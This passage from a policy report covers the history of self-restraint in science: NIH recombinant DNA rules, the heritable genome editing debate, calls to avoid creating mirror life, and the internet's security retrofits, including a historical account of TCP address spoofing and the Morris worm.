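Congress considered many bills but passed none. Fredrickson counts 12 in the Congress of 1977 and 1978, while Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) gives 16. One proposal included fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Kennedy's bill and a House bill got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A milder bill in 1980, which would have required privately funded groups only to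 notify the government of their work, also failed.

Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and the case for them weakened as more experts came to think the risks were low. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed stricter rules if news of the UCSF breach had come out in the spring of 1977, when a law looked inevitable. The story did not come out until 30 September, and Kennedy later withdrew his support for his own bill. The researchers' silence may therefore have helped to prevent a law that would have covered private companies.

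Cambridge, Massachusetts, became the first US city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing opponent of Harvard, seized on the university's plan for a new containment laboratory and held crowded public hearings. In 1976 the city council halted P3 and P4 research, and the halt lasted until early 1977. During that time a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist, visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Nobel laureates on opposite sides. The board recommended the law, which in effect turned the NIH guidelines into a city ordinance. Such an ordinance can bind a company that takes no federal money, but only within the city.

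### Why the NIH loosened the rules

Fredrickson thought it was clear within six months that the guidelines needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew that *E. coli* K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. The NIH had promised regular reviews but had set out no procedure for changing the rules, and the first revision took until December 1978.

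| Date | Main change |
| --- | --- |
| December 1978 | The NIH exempted many experiments it judged harmless, lowered containment for others and created a procedure for future revisions. |
| January 1980 | It lowered containment for some experiments in K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies, and let many researchers notify only their local committee. |
| November 1980 | It lowered physical containment requirements again and simplified notification further. |
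| July 1981 | It exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts. |
| April 1982 | It simplified the rules again, but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. |

The best evidence for these changes concerned how the bacteria behaved. Roy Curtiss, who had supported the moratorium and developed the weakened strain χ1776, came to regard work with K-12 as harmless and asked the NIH to relax the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine. Scientists also showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, so some of the feared combinations were less novel than they had seemed. Another reason was the discovery of introns, stretches within the genes of higher organisms that a cell must cut out before it can make the protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a natural human gene would usually not work in them. Synthetic genes have no introns, so the discovery did not ease concerns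 about them.

The safety record was weaker evidence. In February 1978 Berg drafted a letter saying that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". If one study in a thousand caused a harmful accident, there would still be a 78 per cent chance of no accidents in 250 studies, and that rate would be alarming if an accident could start an epidemic. Many of the studies also took place under the containment rules whose necessity was in question. Direct tests of the risk would have been better evidence, but in 1977 opponents went to court to block one. A judge ruled against them in March 1978.

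Yi argues that commercial interests also contributed to the loosening. They probably added pressure, but the biological evidence would have justified most of the changes anyway. The NIH also rejected the most radical option, a 1981 proposal by David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982, the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for NIH-funded institutions. Johnson's contemporary record of the votes contradicts Distillations, which dates the end of compulsory rules to 1981.

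### What remains in 2026

The guidelines are still a condition of NIH funding and rely on local biosafety committees, which have become somewhat more open. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) notice, institutions must publish the minutes of meetings held since June 2025.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy covering biohazards in general, whether or not they involve recombinant DNA. The public had until 19 October to respond. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), the NIH would enforce the new policy through its funding, so the policy would not by itself cover purely private research. The newer US policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls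 on Congress to close.

### Did the rules succeed?

The rules were widely adopted. The NIH and other federal agencies required the researchers they funded to follow them, Cambridge wrote them into law, and most companies accepted them.

Compliance is harder to judge. Cook-Deegan counts only two violations of the guidelines, by the UCSF group and Cline. The real number is probably higher, given how those two came to light. An observer in Boyer's laboratory during the insulin race wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

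The rules also proved durable. The strictest requirements for K-12 lasted only a few years, but the NIH relaxed them mainly because it learned more, and the committees and the funding condition have lasted half a century. Still, the first revision took two and a half years, which is slow for rules that were supposed to change with the evidence.

James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared the affair to the rush to build fallout shelters. Later evidence supports his view that the danger was small for most work in E. coli K-12. The worry was reasonable in 1974, when nobody had studied the question, but by 1976 the NIH could have learned a good deal by asking more specialists in infection, so some of the delay was avoidable. It is hard to estimate how much harm the delay did, although the UCSF team cloned the rat insulin gene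 within a year after the guidelines appeared.

We can't tell whether the rules prevented any accidents from the decades without a documented public health incident, which defenders of Asilomar cite, because harmless research would have left the same record. The closest thing to a comparison came after 1981, when the NIH exempted most work with E. coli K-12 from the precautions. Scientists then did much more of this work without a disaster, which suggests that strict containment had not been preventing many accidents in it. We can learn much less from the exemption about the most dangerous experiments, such as those with toxin genes, because the NIH kept special controls on them.

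There is better evidence that the rules protected the research itself. In 1976 and 1977, local bans and a restrictive federal law were real possibilities, and the guidelines gave officials something to adopt instead. David Baltimore thinks things would have been "a lot worse" if scientists had not acted. That is plausible as a claim about politics, however large or small the biological danger was.

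Other critics object to who made the decisions. Benjamin Hurlbut and Shobita Parthasarathy, who study the politics of science, argue that the scientists kept the public out of the larger questions by treating the problem as one of laboratory safety. A lot of evidence supports this. The organisers considered but decided against inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research. At the conference, the lawyer Alexander Capron told participants that weighing the risks and benefits was "a social decision". The patent is perhaps the clearest example, since Berg knew about it and most of the people voting on the rules did not.

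The argument was still going on in 2025, when Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, organised a fiftieth-anniversary summit at Asilomar. Campos is more sympathetic to the original meeting, and credits Berg and his colleagues with making room for disagreement when they had little evidence.

The Cambridge review board is some evidence of what wider participation might have changed. Its members were not scientists in the field, yet they endorsed nearly the same safety rules as the NIH. Scientists who feared that the public would ban their work were wrong, at least in that city. But the council had asked the board whether the research was safe, so its answer is little evidence of what residents would have decided about patents or the genetic engineering of humans.

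## Heritable genome editing and mirror life: calls for restraint since 2015

Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference, joined another committee forty years later to consider limits on heritable genome editing. Such editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo so that the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. The committee said it would be irresponsible, for the time being, to produce a child this way. Less than three years later, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

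Since 2024 another group of biologists has asked colleagues not to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. This request has so far been far more successful than the call for restraint on heritable genome editing, but it has also been much easier to follow.

### The 2015 summit

The earlier debate began with CRISPR–Cas9, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into an editing tool. A short piece of RNA guides the protein Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA. Cas9 cuts the DNA, and researchers use the cell's own repair process to alter the sequence. Older tools could also edit DNA at a chosen site, but researchers had to develop a new protein for each site, whereas CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA. *Trust in Science* (Guttinger, 2017) describes the CRISPR revolution as mainly a reduction in effort and cost.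 By 2015 researchers in China had tried CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

In January 2015 eighteen people, most of them biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss the technique. Two papers that spring called for a voluntary ban on using it to make heritable changes in patients. In October a UNESCO bioethics panel called for a moratorium (NDTV). The panel feared that heritable changes would "renew eugenics" (UN News 2015). In December the US, British and Chinese science academies hosted a three-day summit in Washington, attended by almost 500 researchers and others.

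The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), which set out the conclusions of the twelve-member organising committee, supported continued laboratory research, including research on early embryos, provided that nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Edits to blood cells and other cells that patients do not pass on to their children could go through the usual approval process for gene therapy. But the committee said it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Any use would also need regulatory oversight.

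The committee stated clearly that no proposal met these conditions in 2015, but it gave much less guidance on how to tell when one did. It did not say whether the consensus had to be national or global, or who would decide that it existed. By contrast, the Berg letter of 1974 named two types of experiment and asked scientists to wait for a conference early the next year, so a researcher could easily tell what to avoid and roughly for how long.

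No one at the summit had the power to stop a scientist who went ahead. The committee acknowledged that each nation had authority over its own territory, and asked the academies to set up a permanent international forum. The academies' presidents welcomed the idea in the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015), but such a forum could only discuss and recommend. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* called the summit's conclusion "inconclusive". That is a little harsh, since the committee rejected every use proposed at the time, but it fairly describes what happened next.

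A deeper problem with the safety condition was that, although experiments on cells and animals can reveal many errors, nobody can observe how an edit affects a whole human life without first producing an edited person. Guttinger argues that a precautionary ban can end safely only if researchers can study the danger without exposing anyone to it. For the ban on electronic devices during take-off and landing, aircraft makers could test for interference on the ground in planes with no passengers. At Asilomar, containment allowed biologists to study recombinant bacteria while keeping them away from the public. Guttinger argues that the Asilomar strategy does not carry over to human embryos.

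### The edited twins

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team edited their embryos with CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in 2018, and another woman had one edited child the following year.

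The scientist defended the project by citing a committee of the US National Academies, which had concluded in February 2017 that trials of heritable editing might one day be permissible for serious conditions, under strict oversight and where no reasonable alternative existed. The committee meant these conditions to be demanding, and the Shenzhen project did not meet them. Fertility clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on HIV by washing their sperm, which the team also did. The edits did not reproduce the natural CCR5 variant known to protect people, and at least one twin kept a working copy of the gene in some or all of her cells.

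The 2017 report gave the project very little support, but it replaced the position that nobody should proceed with conditions under which somebody might. It provided no means of deciding who met those conditions, so an ambitious researcher could judge for himself whether he did.

A journalist exposed the project, as with the insulin breach of 1977. *MIT Technology Review* reported on 25 November 2018 that He Jiankui's team was trying to produce edited babies, and He confirmed the births in online videos. He was due to speak that week at a second international summit in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known of the plan or suspected it, but none had made it public.

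The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the 2015 position and condemned the births as irresponsible. It considered the risks still too great for clinical trials, but suggested that it was time to define a path towards them. The timing of this suggestion was odd, because the births reported that week had gone against the 2015 position.

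The Chinese state, unlike the summits, could punish people who edited embryos for reproduction. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and found that they had forged ethical review documents. It sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Chinese guidance from 2003 had already prohibited implanting edited embryos for reproduction, but it specified no serious penalty. The government added one through a change to the criminal code that took effect in March 2021.

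### The dispute over a formal moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing in patients. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would allow it. After that, a country could go ahead only if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally and judged that its own society broadly agreed, which removed some of the vagueness of 2015 about who would judge consensus.

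Four of the twelve organisers of the 2015 summit signed, including Berg and the geneticist Eric Lander. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing and another organiser, did not sign. She preferred strict regulation, arguing that a moratorium could last indefinitely and offered no route to responsible use.

A moratorium probably would not have stopped the Shenzhen team, who worked in secret and already had to forge documents. But it might have affected the people around them, because a hospital administrator or a foreign adviser can more easily refuse to help with something plainly off limits than with something acceptable under a list of conditions.

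The argument became more urgent in 2025, when several American start-ups said openly that they were working on embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million and promised to establish whether the technique was safe before trying to produce a child. That May, three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Ethics aside, their members have good reason to want one, because a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in treatments that change only the patient.

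Since late 2015, the United States Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos. Governments can also license fertility clinics, since nobody can turn an edited embryo into a child without one. Both controls work only within a country's borders, and a company with money can move to a place with looser rules.

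### Why mirror life might be dangerous

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Existing life could not evolve into one, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, so a mirror organism could come only from a laboratory. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might be able to develop one in the next ten to thirty years.

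On its own, a mirror bacterium should behave like the ordinary bacterium it was copied from, but how it would interact with other organisms is a concern. Immune systems detect bacteria largely through molecules that fit those on the bacteria, and mirror-image molecules may fit poorly, like a left hand in a right glove. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system normally clears them. If it responded too weakly to mirror bacteria, they could multiply inside the body.

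The same problem could affect animals and plants. Most antibiotics would probably fail against mirror bacteria, and outside the body, the viruses and other predators that keep bacterial numbers down might be unable to attack them. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many kinds of plants and animals, including people.

Chemists raised the possibility in *Science* in 1992, but it did not discourage funders. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

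### The December 2024 warning

In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists from nine countries published the first thorough assessment of the danger from mirror life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, summarised their 299-page technical report. The group included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and synthetic biologists. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

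They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Their specific recommendations were fairly narrow:

- Institutions and governments should not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria.
- Funders should say publicly that they will not pay for it.
- Governments and others should prevent the production of a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome, and consider monitoring purchases of some materials.
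- Research on individual mirror molecules for medicine should continue without new restrictions, as should most work on synthetic cells.

This deliberately broke with the approach of the 1970s, when the Asilomar participants allowed most recombinant DNA research to resume in weakened bacteria and secure laboratories. Adamala and colleagues reject both safeguards for mirror life because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, a weakened organism may evolve, and another scientist could remove the weakness on purpose. Treatments might protect some people or crops, but nobody could distribute them to every wild species. John Glass, one of Adamala's co-authors, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of the group could think of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

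The argument for an outright refusal depends on that worst case, in which a single escape could permanently damage ecosystems worldwide, and on the benefits being small. Adamala and colleagues say that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and the WHO agrees in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that the bacteria would offer little beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition.

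### What institutions did in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, participants at a conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur held the first international conference on the subject in Paris that June. Meetings followed in Manchester and at the US National Academies in September. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which members of the original group organise discussions of the risks, requested the National Academies meeting.

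Several official bodies accepted the main argument. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the technical report independently and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends a global forum to define "red lines" before the technology becomes feasible. UNESCO's bioethics committee, which had asked in 2015 for a moratorium on heritable editing, also recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror life.

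Funders went further than governments. Ireland reports that several US funders have ruled out paying for research that aims to create mirror life, or have said that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to its list of subjects with a potential for misuse. The UK government's *Mirror life* says that an expert meeting held for the government in January 2025 had urged a clear distinction between mirror components and mirror organisms that can copy themselves, so that rules on the organisms would not stifle work on the components.

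None of this is a binding prohibition. In February 2026 Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium, even on research aimed directly at creating a mirror organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not agreed to at least a moratorium on creating one. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is now drafting recommendations for governments. Its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council, a large public funder, and two signatories of the 2024 warning.

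Still, the available evidence suggests scientists are complying. Members of the original group wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, likewise found no research group known to be working on it. These reports come from people in the field and would miss a secret project, but they show that some researchers gave up a goal they had once held openly.

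### Scientists who disagree

Some critics doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that the bacteria would be at a severe competitive disadvantage and would not survive well. Others point out that the sugars on cell surfaces, which help the immune system tell the body's own cells from intruders, vary more in their handedness than proteins and DNA do. The immune system might therefore detect mirror bacteria more readily than experiments with isolated mirror proteins suggest.

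Researchers can test part of the risk from mirror life without building anything dangerous, by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules. In embryo editing, the most important safety evidence can come only from the people at risk. Fady's centre has listed questions about mirror life that can be studied safely, with grants to support the work. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Fady considers the evidence on immune evasion less certain.

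Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes the most detailed case against early restrictions. Zhu (2025) argues that a mirror organism is well beyond present science. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and a mirror one would be far harder. Zhu's own laboratory needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein. Zhu would therefore treat the first ordinary cell assembled from parts as a checkpoint, and argues that there would still be time after it to write rules for mirror life.

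Such a checkpoint has some appeal because officials would know more when they had to act. But it depends on a long gap between the two achievements, and Zhu's main evidence for that gap is that the work is slow today. It also gives people time to build careers and companies around research that the rules would later have to restrict.

Zhu also compares restrictions on mirror biology to banning molecular cloning long before anyone had used it to make insulin. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because bacteria were making human insulin by 1978 even though biologists had halted some cloning experiments in 1974 and the NIH had then imposed strict rules. This suggests that a narrow restriction can leave room for useful applications. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most of the work that Zhu defends.

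The two sides mainly disagree about a few components, above all the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and a mirror version could speed up drug discovery. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016. According to WHO, some scientists consider mirror ribosomes a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made them, but could accept their use outside cells if researchers never put them into a living organism or synthetic cell.

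Drug developers have similar worries about broad rules. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, as saying that "we should not restrict research too early". At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of a framework that tries to cover every danger (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). Narrow red lines would be easier to agree on, but a ban on only the finished organism would still allow researchers to get within one step of making it.

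### Why the second request was easier to follow

Support for the norm against creating mirror life is strongest where researchers would have to give up the least. Almost nobody needs a mirror bacterium for their work, so most researchers can agree not to make one. They disagree about the mirror ribosome, which at least one laboratory has spent a decade trying to build.

Heritable editing also offered limited medical benefits in 2015, as the summit's organisers noted, but a single scientist could hope to become famous by doing it first. The editing tool was already cheap and widespread, so a small team needed only a fertility clinic and willing parents, and could find both without telling anyone who might object. Creating mirror life, by contrast, would take large investments and several major advances, so the main funders can make a real difference by refusing to support it.

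The wording also makes the rule easier to apply, because a funder can check a grant proposal against "Do not create a mirror organism" without first deciding whether society has reached a consensus. Adamala and colleagues left room for a change of mind, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead.

The norm against making mirror life has never faced a serious test, because nobody could have made mirror bacteria by 2026 even without it. The change in what funders and scientists say they will do is better evidence that the norm works, but even that may partly reflect how hard the projects were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects mirror life to become cheaper to make and more people to become able to attempt it. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, found that many scientists and officials initially thought self-regulation might be enough, but that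 many of the experts changed their minds after working through scenarios of how the technology might spread. If a small private team can eventually afford the work, a refusal by public funders will no longer stop it, and governments will need other controls in place by then.

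## Internet protocols built without security, and the cost of adding it later

While biologists were arguing about containment for recombinant DNA, a small group of engineers was designing the internet's protocols, the shared rules that computers still use to exchange data over it. The engineers left out encryption, which hides data from anyone without the key, and authentication, which checks who sent it. They expected to add both later. Other engineers eventually built the missing safeguards, but getting everyone to use them has been much harder, and some are still far from universal in 2026.

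### What TCP/IP does

In early 1973 Robert Kahn, of the US Defense Department's research agency ARPA (later DARPA), took a problem to Vint Cerf at Stanford. The department already had the Arpanet, which linked research computers at fixed sites, and now wanted to use computers in vehicles, ships and aircraft. This required radio and satellite networks, which ran at different speeds and sometimes lost data. Cerf told Wired in 2012 that the problem was how to make all these networks work together as if they were one.

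Their solution, published in 1974, became known as TCP/IP after its two main protocols. The sending computer splits a message into small packets. Under the Internet Protocol (IP), each packet carries the addresses of the sender and the destination, and machines called routers use the destination address to pass the packet from one network to the next. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the sending computer numbers the data so the receiver can put it back in order and the sender can resend anything lost.

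Cerf and Kahn deliberately designed the network to carry packets regardless of their contents, which Cerf calls "just a bag of bits". This design is a large part of why the internet spread, because people could invent new uses for it without changing the network, and anyone who followed the published protocols could build another part of it. But it also meant that nothing in the network checked whether a packet came from the address written on it, or whether somebody had read or altered it on the way.

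### Why the designers left out security

The early network was small, and its users mostly trusted each other. A network database listed about 200 host computers in 1982, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The universities and government agencies that owned the computers were responsible for protecting them. Many academics also disliked tight security. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), a study of the internet's lessons for newer AI agent protocols, quotes the view that scholars should not have to build walls "as high as the sky" to keep some privacy.

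Some people thought about encryption from the start, but much of the expertise was secret. In Freshfields' *Turing with Vint and Whit*, a 2023 conversation with Cerf, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie recalls that Larry Roberts, who funded the Arpanet, went to the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1972 to discuss security. The NSA's research side wanted to do only classified research, which Roberts's office did not want to pay for.

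Cerf began working with the NSA on encrypting packets in about 1975, but the work was classified and he could not share it with most of his colleagues. The available equipment encrypted a continuous stream of data, but packets could arrive out of order, so each one needed a marker to show which part of the key applied to it. Cerf's team built an experimental packet encryptor that solved this. Distributing the keys was a worse problem, which Cerf calls "a nightmare", because someone had to deliver them physically to every user.

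In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Cerf saw at once that it would matter for the internet, but decided to wait. Graduate students were doing most of the work, and he did not want key management to depend on people who also had exams and theses to finish. He thought engineers could add encryption later.

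Accounts differ on how much secrecy mattered. *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* (Leyden, 2014) presents the NSA as the main barrier. But Cerf, quoted in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, says that he had been working on the project for five years, wanted to see whether it worked, and did not want to stop to add public-key cryptography. In *A Flaw In The Design* (Timberg, 2015), he adds that getting the network to work at all was hard enough. Secrecy is a good explanation for the first few years but a weaker one after 1976, because the key ideas of public-key cryptography had been public for more than six years when TCP/IP became compulsory on the Arpanet in 1983.

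Computing power was another obstacle. The public cipher of the time, the Data Encryption Standard, encrypts data in blocks of eight bytes. The security researcher Steven Bellovin cited a time of 2.3 milliseconds per block on a computer that could carry out a million instructions a second. At that rate, encrypting a 1,000-byte packet (125 blocks) in software would have taken nearly 0.3 seconds. Special hardware was faster but expensive, and few civilians had it.

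### How a sender can fake an address

Suppose a university's server accepts commands without a password from the computer at address 10, which belongs to a trusted colleague. An attacker at address 66 sends the server a packet but writes 10 as the sender's address. The routers deliver the packet anyway, because they use only the destination address to forward it. The packet looks just like one from the colleague when it reaches the server.

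TCP makes it a little harder to impersonate another computer. To open a connection, a computer sends a request, the server replies with a starting number, and the computer has to send that number back. If an attacker forges another computer's address, the server's reply goes to that computer, so the attacker never sees it and has to guess the number.

In 1985 Robert Morris, then at Bell Labs, showed that it was often easy to guess the number a server would assign to its next connection. In Berkeley's widely used version of Unix, the number came from a counter that rose by 128 every second and by another 64 with each new connection. An attacker could open an ordinary connection, receive the number 50,000, and know that the next would be 50,064 if no second had ticked over, or 50,192 if one had. The attacker could then fake a trusted colleague's address, send back the right number and give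 the server a command. The colleague's real computer would normally break off a connection it had not asked for, so the attacker would also flood it with requests or wait until it was switched off.

Bellovin's *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, published in April 1989, was a wider analysis centred on this attack. It argued that some flaws were in the protocols themselves, so even perfectly written software would have them. For example, the protocols that routers used to exchange routes had little or no authentication, so an attacker could announce a false route and divert other people's traffic.

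The official TCP specification called for a counter that rose 250,000 times a second, much faster than Berkeley's. Bellovin calculated that this would not be enough either. An attacker who could predict the network's delay to within 10 milliseconds would face about 2,500 possible numbers. At five seconds a try, the attacker would have a reasonable chance of succeeding within about two hours and would almost certainly succeed within a day.

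Fifteen years later, Bellovin reprinted the paper in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, with comments on what he had got wrong. He conceded that trusting a computer because of its address was a practice of Berkeley's software that no official standard had approved. TCP's designers had never promised that its sequence numbers would be hard to guess. So the Berkeley programmers deserve part of the blame for this attack, though TCP/IP gave them no secure way to identify a machine.

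Few people paid attention to the number-guessing attack until the hacker Kevin Mitnick used it some years later against security expert Tsutomu Shimomura's computers. Bellovin (1996), in *Sequence Number Attacks*, then proposed a small change to make the numbers much harder to predict. He regarded it as a stopgap because the proper remedy was cryptographic authentication, which he expected to take a long time to deploy. Meanwhile, the internet was "left without a safe, secure mechanism for remote login".

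### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Morris, by then a graduate student at Cornell, released what is now known as the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. Bommasani and colleagues say he wanted to count the machines on the internet. But the worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they could run nothing else. It reached thousands of computers overnight. Timberg reports that David Clark, an MIT scientist, was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news arrived. Most sites removed the worm within two days, and it destroyed no files.

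Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Someone reportedly got it by taking an estimate that 10 per cent of MIT's machines were infected and applying that rate to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought the number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

Estimates of the cost vary even more. The Harvard researcher put it at between $100,000 and $10 million, while Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, gives $96 million. The $100,000 figure must be too low, because GAO reports that two government laboratories alone estimated their combined losses at $172,500, mostly in staff time. The $96 million figure looks implausibly high, because it works out to more than $15,000 for each of the 6,200 infected computers Zalud counts. Court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* put the clean-up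 at $200 to $53,000 per site, and a site could have many computers.

The Morris worm is weak evidence that TCP/IP was insecure, though people often cite it as proof. It got in through bugs in two common programs, guessed passwords, and used a feature that let users move between trusted machines without a password. It did not need Morris's own method for faking addresses. The network would have delivered the worm just as quickly if every packet had been encrypted.

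The worm is better evidence that nobody was in charge of security. By then the internet had more than 500 separate networks and about 60,000 host computers. Users who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and more than a month later several software suppliers had reportedly still not fixed the flaws it had used. Agencies set up emergency response teams, and GAO recommended a central body to coordinate security.

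In 1983 the Defense Department permanently disabled the Arpanet's old protocol, which forced every computer on the network to move to TCP/IP. It could do that because it paid for the network, which was still small. It could have used the same power to require some basic authentication if a practical version had been ready. By 1989 no single organisation could have forced such a switch.

### How long the additions took

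Four later protocols show how slow retrofitting has been. Bucknall and colleagues collected the figures for their use in 2026.

| Protocol | What it does | Standardised | Use in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTTPS | Encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check that it has reached the right site | 2000 | Widespread |
| DNSSEC | Adds signatures to the directory that turns site names into addresses, so that computers can detect forged entries | 2005, replacing a 1999 version | Under 10 per cent |
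| RPKI | Lets networks check who is entitled to announce a route to a set of addresses | 2012 | About 50 per cent coverage |
| IPv6 | Replaces IP's address format with a much longer one | 1998 | About 50 per cent of users |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared exactly. IPv6 is also mainly a way to provide more addresses, not a security measure, but it is a useful comparison because the need for it was so obvious. The original format allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and Cerf said in 2012 that they had run out the year before. Yet 28 years after engineers standardised the replacement, only about half of users have it. The two formats are incompatible, so early adopters had to pay for the new one while still supporting the old one.

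DNSSEC and RPKI have a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all took part, but nobody gains much by going first. Suppose ten networks could each adopt a system for checking one another's messages. It costs each network 6 a year, and a network gains 1 for every other network that also uses it, since a check works only if both sides take part. If all ten adopt, each gains 9 and comes out 3 ahead. But the first to adopt pays 6 and gains nothing, and later ones also lose money unless at least six others have already joined, so all ten may reasonably wait forever.

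This is the same lock-in as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, with the costs made explicit. A funder or regulator could end it by requiring seven of the networks to adopt the system, after which the other three would gain by joining. Making the system cheaper could also work. If it cost only 1, any three networks that adopted it together would gain more than they spent.

Some safeguards have an even worse problem, because almost all the benefit goes to people other than those who install them. A network can block outgoing packets that carry false sender addresses, but this mainly protects strangers from its own users. In "Smurf" attacks, for instance, the attacker sent a request to every machine on a network and gave the victim's address as the sender's, so all the machines replied to the victim at once. Bellovin reports that these attacks became fairly rare after routers stopped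 forwarding such requests by default. The change probably worked because most administrators did not have to decide anything.

### What finally moved HTTPS

The 1996 standard for HTTP, the basic protocol of the web, also lacked encryption, even though the company Netscape was already developing a way to encrypt web connections. The encrypted version, HTTPS, became a standard in 2000, but for years websites used it mostly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all.

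HTTPS should have spread more easily than DNSSEC because, once browsers supported it, a single website could protect its visitors without waiting for other sites to adopt it. But the site's owner had to buy a certificate, a signed file that confirms the site's identity, and setting it up was difficult even for experts. Small sites had little reason to take on this expense and effort, because visitors suffered most of the harm if someone spied on the connection.

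Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS normal:

- **Free certificates.** Let's Encrypt, a certificate provider, gave them away and automated much of the work of installing them.
- **Browser warnings.** Browsers began to tell people when a connection was not secure, so an owner who did nothing risked losing visitors.
- **A government mandate.** The United States required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

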